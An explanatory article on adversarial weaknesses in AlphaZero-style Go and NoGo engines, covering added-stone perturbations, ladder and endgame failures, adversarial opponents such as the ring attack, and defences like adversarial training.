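A stone inside a player's own secure area is less likely to be harmless than in Go. Suppose it is Black's turn and only spare moves are left, four for Black and three for White. White runs out first, so Black wins. If an added black stone uses up one of Black's moves, both players have three, so Black runs out first and loses. This is another exception to the search's assumption that an extra stone never hurts its owner.

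For NoGo, Lan and colleagues dropped the rule that added stones must lie in someone's territory. Their test for a single meaningless stone requires passes, which NoGo forbids, and they don't explain how they handled this.

The experiment used a 9-by-9 board. The examiner was an engine trained with the AlphaZero method and running 800 simulations, and the target was the same engine's network without search. The researchers cite *Learning to Stop* (2020), an earlier paper by several of them, for this engine. The engine in that paper has a ten-block network and won 98% of its games against HaHaNoGo, a conventional program.

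NoGo has no human experts, so Lan and colleagues used HaHaNoGo as the verifier. It searches a tree of moves but doesn't evaluate positions with a neural network. It was strong for its time. *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that it beat the reigning champion, HappyNoGo, at a 2016 competition. That paper gave HaHaNoGo 100,000 simulations as a benchmark. As a verifier, it had only 1,000 simulations and lost all 1,000 of its games against the target.

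Lan and colleagues then searched 20 games that the target had played against itself, covering an average of about 10,000 altered positions per game. In 50% of the games, they found a policy failure at the 0.5 threshold that the verifier could confirm. With only 20 games, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 70%.

Those ten failures came from at most about 200,000 altered boards, so confirmed failures occurred on at least one board in 20,000. The networks of Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI failed at a similar rate in Go, one in 17,000 or 18,000, but their rate includes failures that no weaker player had checked.

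Lan and colleagues remark that, intuitively, the target should not make a critical mistake that the verifier would avoid. The target's 1,000 wins support this intuition only for positions that arise in ordinary games, where it was much stronger. It could still do worse than the verifier on boards that neither would normally reach.

Unlike human judges, the program HaHaNoGo could not guess which answer the researchers expected, and it could check every example without getting tired. It also didn't share a network with the examiner, so the two were less likely to make the same error. But a program weak enough to lose every game will sometimes rate a good move as bad, and it could then confirm a failure that was really the examiner's mistake. Lan and colleagues don't report how often HaHaNoGo wrongly rejected good moves or how many failures it could not confirm, so the NoGo results can't be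 compared with the 100% and 70% from the human study.

In some NoGo positions, an exact search could replace both judges. A late position on a 9-by-9 board, with perhaps a dozen legal moves left, is small enough for a computer to search every continuation to the end. This is unlikely to be fast on all large boards, because Burke and colleagues prove that deciding who wins is PSPACE-complete on square boards. The program starts from the end of each game, so some of its failures may well come from positions small enough to search. The search could show whether the added stones had changed the winner and whether the target's move was a losing one. Lan and colleagues don't report such a check.

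## How these blunders differ from ordinary hard positions

Players and researchers knew before 2022 that strong Go engines get some positions wrong. In the conference version of their paper, Lan and colleagues list three known weaknesses. Engines handle certain patterns poorly, such as ladders and very long groups. Some positions contain a brilliant move, called a tesuji, that an engine may need millions of simulations to find. Others are blind spots, where the network gives the best move a probability of almost zero.

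"Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?" argues that its examples differ from misread ladders, which engines get wrong in ordinary positions. In its examples, the engine plays well on the original board and blunders once meaningless stones are added. The paper's program also finds failures automatically.

In the preprint version of the paper, Lan and colleagues make a different distinction. They write that the engine's losing move at a blind spot looks reasonable to amateurs even when they know the best move, so such positions are hard for both people and engines.

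A ladder is often the first tactic a beginner learns, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), so almost any player can confirm that an engine has misread one. The preprint's reason for excluding blind spots therefore doesn't exclude ladders, but the conference version's reason does, because an engine can misread a ladder without first having solved a nearly identical board.

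### Ladders, brilliant moves and blind spots

A ladder can run for dozens of moves across the whole board, although each step has only one sensible move. Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders. Lan and colleagues blame the local nature of convolutional networks. Locality can't be an absolute limit, since the layers of a 20-block network like KataGo's can in principle combine points 42 lines apart, but the network has to learn to carry the information that far.

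Wu avoided much of this problem by having ordinary code read ladders for KataGo. The network's input marks stones that a ladder can capture now or could have captured one or two turns ago, and moves that would start a successful ladder. It also marks stones with one, two or three liberties, so the network can skip some of the counting that long groups require.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes the ladder problem as solved in KataGo, but sunshower, a user of the Life In 19x19 forum, posted a ladder position as a counterexample. The highest-rated 40-block KataGo network of the time still suggested a losing move there after more than 500,000 playouts (simulations). An earlier 40-block network had no trouble with the position, so it was not too hard for a network of that size. Sunshower asked whether further training might introduce new blind spots.

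Shih and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the study of added stones, give examples of brilliant moves. They analysed programs that prove the answers to life-and-death problems, in which one player tries to save a group and the other to kill it. The better program solved 83 of 106 problems from Cho Chikun's *Life and Death Dictionary* within five minutes each.

In one of these problems, White has to sacrifice three stones in the corner to live. The network gave the right first move a probability of 11%, the second highest on the board. But once White played it, the network put Black's chance of success at over 99%. The search eventually lowered this to about 2.5%, and the better program examined 22,992 positions to prove that White lives.

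Another problem turns on a technique called *ishinoshita*, in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then captures the opponent's stones in return. Even experienced players find it difficult. Here too, the network was almost certain that the wrong side would succeed, and the search had to correct it. Shih and colleagues suspect that such shapes were too rare in the training data. (Their network has only five blocks and specialises in these problems, so its errors don't show how a large KataGo network would do.)

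Even experts can be wrong about positions like these. For one problem, Cho's book gives a single correct first move, but the programs proved that another also works. Openings can be hard too. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* mentions variations of the Flying Dagger opening sequence in which a player must find unusual moves to avoid falling behind. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post about training KataGo on one famously hard problem, lists large fights and unusual shapes as two weaknesses of modern engines.

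### A shared cause

In the opening example, KataGo misses E1 because its policy gives the move too low a probability, which is also the definition of a blind spot. The search has no information about why the probability is low, so it spends its simulations on other moves whether the cause is two added stones or a rare shape.

The arithmetic used for E1 also suggests how improbable a move must be for a search as long as sunshower's to miss it. If the network rated the moves equally good and put nearly all its probability on one of them, Wu's version of the search would leave any move with a probability below about 0.03% untried after 500,000 simulations. But sunshower's search may have failed for other reasons. For example, the network might have misjudged the positions that the ladder leads to, as Shih and colleagues' network did after the sacrifice in the corner.

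The search goes wrong in the same way in a blind spot and in a failure caused by added stones. Lan and colleagues argue that the two differ in what the network already knows, and cite the engine's success on the original board as evidence. This evidence is good but not conclusive. In the opening example, the latest move on the original board, White's E3, gives KataGo a strong hint to look near E1, and the added stones remove that hint. KataGo may never have been able to find E1 reliably without it.

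If so, the added stones exposed a weakness that could also appear in a normal game, since players often leave a fight unfinished and play elsewhere for several moves before one of them returns to it. Lan and colleagues could have tested this by collecting natural positions where the best move is far from the last few moves and measuring how often the network misses it, but they don't report doing so.

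### Endgames with proven answers

It helps to know the right answer for certain in all these comparisons. Husna and Müller studied the late endgame, where this is possible. By then, safe stones and settled territory cover most of the board, and only small areas remain open.

Their solver first identifies the safe stones and territories, then divides the rest of the board into areas that don't affect one another. It searches each area separately, which takes much less computation than searching the whole board because it doesn't have to consider every order in which players might switch between areas. For each area it computes an exact combinatorial game theory value, which accounts for what either player could gain by moving there.

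The solver then compares the moves by their incentive, meaning how much each improves the position in its own area. If one move's incentive is at least as good as all the others', that move is optimal and the solver doesn't need to search further. But some incentives can't be ranked, because one move might gain more immediately while another gains less but makes a threat, and which is better can depend on the other areas. In that case, the solver searches only the moves that could still be best. This approach works even for puzzles with solutions longer than 60 moves.

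Husna and Müller used 22 puzzles from *Mathematical Go*, a 1994 book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. White moves first in each and wins by half a point with perfect play, so White loses by giving up even one point. They also used altered versions of these puzzles from Müller's earlier work. These have the same local values, but safe stones separate the open areas more clearly, so the solver can handle them.

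The tests used KataGo with a strong 18-block network and with a weak 6-block one. KataGo's moves can change from run to run, so the table gives the share of puzzles in which it chose a winning move, averaged over five runs.

| Network and search | Original puzzles | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, no search | 58.2% | 61.8% |
| Strong, 100 visits | 73.6% | 77.3% |
| Weak, no search | 40.0% | 35.5% |
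| Weak, 100 visits | 43.6% | 40.9% |

(The 77.3% may be a slip. Husna and Müller also report an average of 16.8 correct answers for that case, which is 76.4% of 22.)

The altered puzzles resemble Lan and colleagues' altered boards, but their equivalence to the originals is established mathematically rather than by an engine's evaluation. On average, the alterations made almost no difference. The strong network solved about one more puzzle with them, and the weak network about one fewer. One would expect this from a player that understands the position and isn't distracted by its surroundings.

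But an average can hide failures of the kind that Lan and colleagues looked for. Without search, the strong network solved an average of 12.8 original puzzles and 13.6 altered ones. It could have solved nearly the same puzzles in both forms. At the other extreme, it could have failed the altered versions of about eight puzzles it had solved and solved the altered versions of about nine it had failed. Husna and Müller don't report results for each pair of puzzles, so we can't tell how many results the alteration changed.

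Each puzzle also has only one altered version, and nobody chose it to mislead KataGo. Lan and colleagues' program could try thousands of altered versions of a board, looking for one on which the network failed. If a network fails on one altered board in 100,000, a test with 22 boards will almost certainly miss such a failure. Husna and Müller's result suggests that an ordinary harmless change rarely hurts a strong network much, but rare changes could still hurt it badly.

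### When more search makes things worse

Husna and Müller doubled the search ten times, from 100 to 102,400 visits. The weak network improved steadily but still solved only about 60% of the original and altered puzzles at the end. The strong network improved at first and then got worse.

In the original puzzle C.3, the only winning move is K1. The network at first strongly favoured J13, but the search shifted to F11, which had started with a low probability. After 25,600 visits, nearly all further visits went to F11, which loses. The search did explore K1, increasingly for a while and then less, but KataGo never gave any move a winning chance above 0.4, although K1 wins by force.

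In the altered version of C.11, White has four winning moves. KataGo began to choose one of them, P9, after about 1,600 visits, but with a longer search it switched to C5, which loses. It also gave losing moves high winning chances and failed to distinguish them from the winning ones.

A likely reason is that the bonus for exploring a move shrinks as the search grows. For a move with a 20% probability and a fifth of the visits, Wu's formula gives a bonus of about 0.1 after 100 visits and about 0.003 after 102,400. When the network rates a winning move and a losing one almost equally, a long search therefore chooses between them based on tiny errors in the network's values. Husna and Müller conclude that a correct choice in several of these endgames is due more to chance, even in long searches.

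With the added stones, by contrast, more search usually helped once it was past a handful of simulations. If Lan and colleagues' examiner had judged C.3 as KataGo did here, their program would have skipped it when looking for losing moves, because the position would have seemed already lost. In C.11, the examiner would have rated the losing move about as highly as the winning one, and the program would have recorded no failure. So their method can't detect mistakes like these, and giving the examiner a longer search wouldn't necessarily help.

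Husna and Müller cite an earlier comparison of Leela Chess Zero with perfect play in chess endgames, where a small search sometimes replaced the network's correct move with a wrong one. Lan and colleagues similarly found that KataGo was easier to mislead when it used five simulations than when it used its network alone.

KataGo did much better outside the hardest puzzles. Husna and Müller played out nine of the altered puzzles with perfect moves and used the 126 positions along the way as new tests. These have fewer open areas and usually more than one winning move. With 100 visits, the strong network chose a winning move in 98.3% of them. When KataGo played from these positions to the end against the solver, using 500 visits, it kept the win in 90.8% of games. A lower rate is expected there because a single wrong move can lose the game. If each difficult move had a 98.3% chance of being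 right, KataGo would get five or six in a row right only about 91% of the time.

In the positions where one incentive beat all the others, KataGo with the strong network and 100 visits found a winning move 97.6% of the time but the best move only 85% of the time. It seems to play any move that wins, even when another is better.

### When an added stone should change the evaluation

An engine isn't necessarily wrong to change its move or evaluation when a stone is added, because stones often matter far from where they stand. To call the change unjustified, one needs to know that the stone has no bearing on the outcome.

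Shih and colleagues' programs can prove that stones outside a certain area don't affect whether a single group lives or dies. Suppose that White is trying to live and Black moves first. For each black move, the program looks for a white reply that leads to unconditional safety in Benson's sense, and notes the part of the board on which that safety depends. The same reply works if Black plays anywhere outside this part, so the program can treat those moves as passes. The parts for all of Black's moves together form the problem's relevance zone. White lives on any board with the same stones inside the zone, regardless of the stones outside it.

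A stone added outside the zone therefore provably doesn't affect whether the group lives. A tester could add stones there and, without an examiner, check whether an engine still finds the move that saves the group. Shih and colleagues use the zones to speed up solving and don't report such a test. The method doesn't account for territory elsewhere, so it couldn't show that an added stone leaves the winner of the game unchanged.

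The zones also show that judging at a glance which stones matter can be unreliable. In two of the seven problems that Shih and colleagues examine in detail, the zone stretched far from the stones in the book's diagram. Part of one of these zones was unnecessary, because the program had chased White's stones further than it needed to. So although stones outside a zone can't matter, some stones inside it may not matter either.

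No such proof is available for a whole board in the middle of a game, but one can measure how much extra stones change an engine's judgement. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* to study what they call strategic tension, the degree to which the fates of different parts of the board depend on one another.

The tension calculation starts with KataGo's ownership map. Empty points with a prediction between 0.05 and 0.75 in either player's favour form contested zones. The calculation then places a stone for the player to move on a random empty point and records how much the predicted ownership shifts around each group and within each zone. For each pair of groups, it multiplies the two shifts, so shifts of 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.06. It averages this product over five random stones in the main analyses and takes the absolute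 value. The strength of the link between the two groups depends on this value, the distance between them and their liberties. Links between a group and a zone work similarly. The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the resulting table of links, and it is high when many groups and zones depend strongly on one another.

A good player would expect most of these shifts, because a stone in a contested area can save one group and endanger another, and playing any stone uses up a turn. Lan and colleagues removed both causes. They left the same player to move after adding stones, and their 0.8 ownership limit kept the stones out of what Cerioli and colleagues would call a contested zone. A sound evaluation should therefore barely change. If it changes sharply, either the stone has a hidden effect, such as blocking a ladder, or the engine is wrong.

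Tension alone can't separate these cases, because it measures how much KataGo's judgement changes, not whether it should change. If a random stone in secure territory made the network misjudge the position, the formula would count that error as a link between groups. The formula reduces links between distant groups but ignores how far away the random stone was. Cerioli and colleagues found that KataGo's ownership maps broadly agreed with Leela Zero's in 50 positions, but they compared the maps before the stone was added, not the changes it caused.

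One could adapt their method by comparing an engine's reactions to random stones in contested zones and in secure territory. Many reactions to stones in contested zones would be justified, but large reactions to stones in secure territory would be suspicious and worth checking with a proof or a stronger engine.

Some evidence suggests that the failures don't cluster on tense boards, where a lot is undecided. Cerioli and colleagues found higher tension in games between very unequal players, for example when KataGo with 1,000 visits faced KataGo with 2. Lan and colleagues found failures hardest to produce in unequal games, probably because one move could no longer change the winner. Tension is also only weakly related to who is winning. In 70 games between AlphaGo and professionals, changes in the winning chances explained about 2% of the variation in how tension changed from move to move.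 A board can therefore be very tense when the game is already decided, but a policy failure requires a game that can still be lost.

### Telling the kinds apart

The table compares the failures by four things that an observer can check.

| Failure | Does the engine solve a near-identical board? | Can an amateur confirm the mistake? | What does more search do? | What does a different move history do? |
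|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless stones | Yes, by definition | Usually, given the original move | Makes failures rarer, at least up to 50 simulations | Often helps |
| Misread ladder | Not necessarily | Usually | Can fail to help even past 500,000 playouts | Not measured |
| Brilliant move | Not necessarily | Only by working out the sequence | Usually finds the move in the end | Not measured |
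| Half-point endgame | Possibly; results for each pair are unpublished | Rarely, without a solver | Helps, then can hurt | Not measured |

The solved board is the most informative of these, but a single one can mislead, because a network that is right half the time on boards of a certain kind will also solve many of the originals. A better measure would be the share of altered versions that the engine fails on. If it fails on only a few of the versions with meaningless stones added, the stones in those versions caused the failures. If it fails on most of them, the position itself is hard for the engine, and it solved the original by luck. KataGo's low failure rate per board suggests that most of Lan and colleagues' examples are of the first kind, but they don't report the share for any position.

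Some examples fall between these blunders and ordinary hard positions. In one, the engine fails to save White's threatened group. It solved the original position, so the added stones triggered the mistake, but people found the mistake hard to confirm because the position is as difficult for them as an ordinary life-and-death problem.

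## Positions set up by a tester and positions reached in play

Every failure that Lan and colleagues counted happened on a board their program had edited. They acknowledge as a limitation that they can identify positions where an engine blunders but have no systematic way to steer an engine into one. They suggest that someone might train an opponent against a particular engine and give that opponent the weaknesses their search had found.

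The edited boards are legal, because the added stones are ordinary moves at the end of a game record. But the target is on turn in the original position, so an edited board can arise in play only if the target makes the first of the two added moves itself, by passing or by playing a stone that achieves nothing. In the opening example, KataGo would have to play B19 while the white group can still be killed. In the original position it plays E1, and White can't force a different move.

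White could try to reach the same board by another route, for example by playing P1 much earlier and hoping that Black answers at B19. The game would then continue as before, but the latest move in the record would be White's E3, and with that record KataGo's network finds E1. Failures that depend on a misleading record may therefore disappear on any route a real game could take. Failures caused by the stones themselves could remain, but Lan and colleagues don't report how many of their failures are of that kind.

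### An opponent that may only play moves

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a network to beat KataGo in complete games, without editing the board. KataGo's network stayed fixed while the opponent learned from its own moves against it. During its search, the opponent could also query KataGo's network to predict its replies. Wang and colleagues preferred this method to altering what an agent observes, because an attacker often can't do that in practice.

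The first opponent in "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" won more than 99% of its games against KataGo without search and 54% when KataGo searched with 64 simulations. The opponent secured a small corner, let KataGo surround the rest of the board and scattered weak stones there. KataGo could easily have captured those stones, but it passed, the opponent passed too, and the game ended.

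The games used the Tromp-Taylor rules, common in computer Go, which treat every stone left on the board as alive. KataGo got no points for the large area it had surrounded because enemy stones were still in it, so the opponent won with the points in its corner. Lan and colleagues objected that players normally settle which stones are dead before counting, and that KataGo wins these games under any realistic judgement.

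They are right about how people would score the games. KataGo still made an error under the rules in force, which were similar to those of its training games, but the error was about when to stop playing. It evaluated the stones themselves correctly, so these games are poor evidence that it misreads a board.

The objection doesn't apply to the later version of the paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, which appeared at ICML in 2023. Wang and colleagues first protected KataGo against passing too early, and the old opponent then lost all 1,000 of its games. They trained a new opponent against the protected engine. The new opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, which KataGo evaluates as safe, and then captures the whole group. Capturing that many stones wins the game under any scoring rules.

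The new opponent also beat the version of KataGo without the protection, winning 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo had 4,096 visits per move. With 10 million visits per move, which take more than an hour on a fast home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games (95% confidence interval about 58% to 83%). These searches are far larger than the 50 simulations at which Lan and colleagues stopped. Despite these wins, the opponent plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs.

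### The value of a matched pair and of a lost game

The rules of Go decide who won, so a lost game needs no examiner. Lan and colleagues' program uses KataGo with 800 simulations as its examiner, and it would probably have missed the ring weakness because the examiner would share the target's error. Even with 4,096 simulations, KataGo typically estimated its winning chance at above 99% for most of a game it was about to lose, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

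KataGo chose all its own moves on the way to the loss, so the game also shows that the weakness can cause losses in real play. An engine that fails on one edited board in 100,000 might never reach such a board in a game. One member of Wang's team, a Go expert, learned the ring strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and he also beat it after giving it nine handicap stones. In the study of added stones, people only had to recognise mistakes that were shown to them.

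When an engine loses after some 300 moves, the cause might be the ring, the stones inside it or something much earlier in the game. With a matched pair, the cause is known from the start, because the engine plays well on one board and badly on another that differs by two stones.

To study the ring, Wang and colleagues made their own matched pairs by taking positions with a ring-shaped group and changing one stone to break the ring. They then compared the activations inside KataGo's network, which are the numbers each layer passes to the next. The two boards produced similar activations in layer 25 but very different ones in a few channels of layer 26. As a control, they changed a stone in positions where the ring was already broken. This did not produce the unusual pattern, so the pattern was a response to the ring rather than to any changed stone. They caution that the channels in layer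 26 may not be the root of the problem.

Wu hypothesizes that information travels around the ring and the network can't detect when it has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe.

The same paper includes a position its researchers built by hand. Black has several disconnected columns of stones and can win by following a simple rule. If White plays between two of the columns, Black connects them at once. Otherwise, Black connects any other two. This eventually joins all the columns and captures a large white group. When KataGo plays both sides from this position, Black loses 40% of the time.

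The simple rule proves that Black is winning, so this test needs neither an examiner nor a completed game between strong players. But it lacks a nearly identical board that KataGo handles well, and its position looks nothing like one from a normal game. Wang and colleagues say finding such boards is easier than training an opponent, but still a useful way to probe for weaknesses. They say a board of this kind inspired the project. They discovered the ring weakness only through the training.

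### Small games with known answers

Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, looked for failures with a method between editing a board and playing to win. They trained AlphaZero-style programs on games small enough to have known solutions, so they could check the network's value estimates against the true results.

Grupen and colleagues checked every legal position in ordinary tic-tac-toe. The program played perfectly, but its value estimate was badly wrong in about 4% of positions, mostly ones it had rarely or never visited in training. Sometimes the policy picked the winning move while the value estimate predicted a loss. They argue that search hides such errors, because a program can play perfectly even when its network's policy and value estimate disagree.

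For tic-tac-toe on a 4-by-4 board and for Connect Four, a trained program played 100,000 games against itself and was forced to choose the move its search rated least likely. The games reached legal positions that training had probably neglected. Endgame positions were kept if the program's value estimate was far from the true value, which left 10,241 for tic-tac-toe and 52,768 for Connect Four.

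The average value errors there were 2.63 and 2.36, which can't be compared directly with the Go results. The network's values run from −1 to 1, so a plain error can't exceed 2, and these must be squared errors, which can reach 4. Their square roots are about 1.62 and 1.54, or 0.81 and 0.77 on the scale of winning chances from 0 to 1. The cut-off for keeping a position was a squared error above 1. This equals an error above 0.5 in winning chances, nearly the same threshold that Lan and colleagues used for most value failures. Because the averages cover only positions that passed the cut-off, they measure how large the errors were in those positions and don't give a failure rate.

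Grupen and colleagues also measured how much the policy and the value disagree. They turned the value into a second policy by looking one move ahead and giving each move a probability proportional to e^v, where v is the value of the resulting position. They computed the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the search's policy and this second policy, which is zero when the two are identical. It averaged 1.41 in 4-by-4 tic-tac-toe and 0.975 in Connect Four.

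Part of that divergence comes from the formula. Suppose a player has six legal moves, one winning and five losing, and the network values all of them perfectly. The formula gives the winning move a probability of only e / (e + 5/e), or about 60%. If the search puts all its probability on the winning move, the divergence is about 0.52, even though the policy and the value agree completely. The measure is therefore better for comparing two programs than for judging one.

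In their remedy, the program sometimes picks its training moves by the network's value estimate instead of by search. It also trains on a rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copy of each position, choosing the copy whose estimated value differs most from the original's. On the collected positions, the average squared error fell to 1.20 in 4-by-4 tic-tac-toe and 1.29 in Connect Four. Some of this gain may come from the choice of positions, because the researchers picked boards on which plain AlphaZero failed, and a second plain network with different random errors might also do better on them. The typical error was still about 0.55 in winning probability.

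Grupen and colleagues suggest that their findings may explain the Go failures, because boards with wasted stones are also rare in training. They didn't test this on Go.

### Training on the positions found

The obvious remedy is to train an engine on the positions it gets wrong. Lan and colleagues suggest doing this with their own examples but report no results from it. They also hope their method can serve as a benchmark, because an engine that generalises well should find a decent move on any board.

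KataGo's developers have tried the remedy on the ring weakness by including special positions in its training since December 2022. At first, about 0.1% of its self-play games started from one of these positions, partway through a ring attack. Wu chose the positions by hand from the games of Wang and colleagues' opponent. He spent hours making matched pairs by adding versions in which the same group has a different number of liberties or eyes.

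By May 2023, KataGo won 94.1% of 2,000 games without search against the opponent it had been trained to resist, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project's website. Before the training, it had lost every such game. Wang and colleagues then continued training their opponent against the improved networks, and it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The opponent still used a ring, but at the side of the board instead of in the corner.

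In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested this defence on later KataGo networks. By then KataGo's developers had raised the share of special starting positions to a few tenths of a percent. The paper also tested two new defences. In the first, an engine learned to beat an opponent, and the opponent then learned to beat the improved engine, for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of the engine's training games were against the latest opponent. In the second, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the way convolutional networks combine nearby points.

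The table shows how newly trained opponents did against each defence.

| Defended engine | New opponent's method | Engine's visits per move | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by the final-round opponent | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by a separately trained opponent | 512 | 81% |
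| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the opponent capture two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. This brings one of the opponent's dead groups back to life. The attack doesn't depend on a ring of stones, but it works less well when KataGo searches more.

All the defences failed against new opponents, although some made attacking harder. The separately trained opponent that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. The final-round opponent took only 26% as much computation to train as its target, and the separately trained one took less than 5%. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, but that the defence doesn't protect even against variants that look almost the same to a person.

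An engine trained on the failures that Lan and colleagues found with meaningless stones might handle those boards and still fail on others. A fair test of this training would repeat the search on new games and compare failure rates per board, not per game.

Added stones should be easier to train against than the ring in one respect. Tseng and colleagues say that finding new attacks was the bottleneck in their nine rounds, taking 18 times as much computation as the defence, because each attack meant training an opponent. Searching for added stones requires no such training. It is fairly quick against a network playing without search, and could supply thousands of examples.

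Training on games that start after two wasted moves would make a network rely less on the record of recent moves. This should help on edited boards, but if Wu is right about the value of that record, it might make the network's predictions slightly worse in normal play. Using only a small share of such games, as Wu did for the ring, would limit the damage.

### Networks since 2022

None of these later studies repeated the search for meaningless stones, so they give no failure rates from such a search for the networks of 2025 or 2026. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024, and they tested it against trained opponents.

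The vision transformer result is somewhat relevant to KataGo's switch to transformers in August 2026, because it shows that changing the architecture doesn't by itself remove a weakness shared by many Go engines. But the network that Tseng and colleagues trained was weaker than KataGo at the same amount of search, and it needed about 32,768 visits to reach the level of top human players. A stronger transformer might respond differently to rings or added stones.

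Lan and colleagues published their code, so others could run the same test on current networks. They would need a stronger examiner than the 40-block network of 2022, because a current network might judge positions better than that one does.
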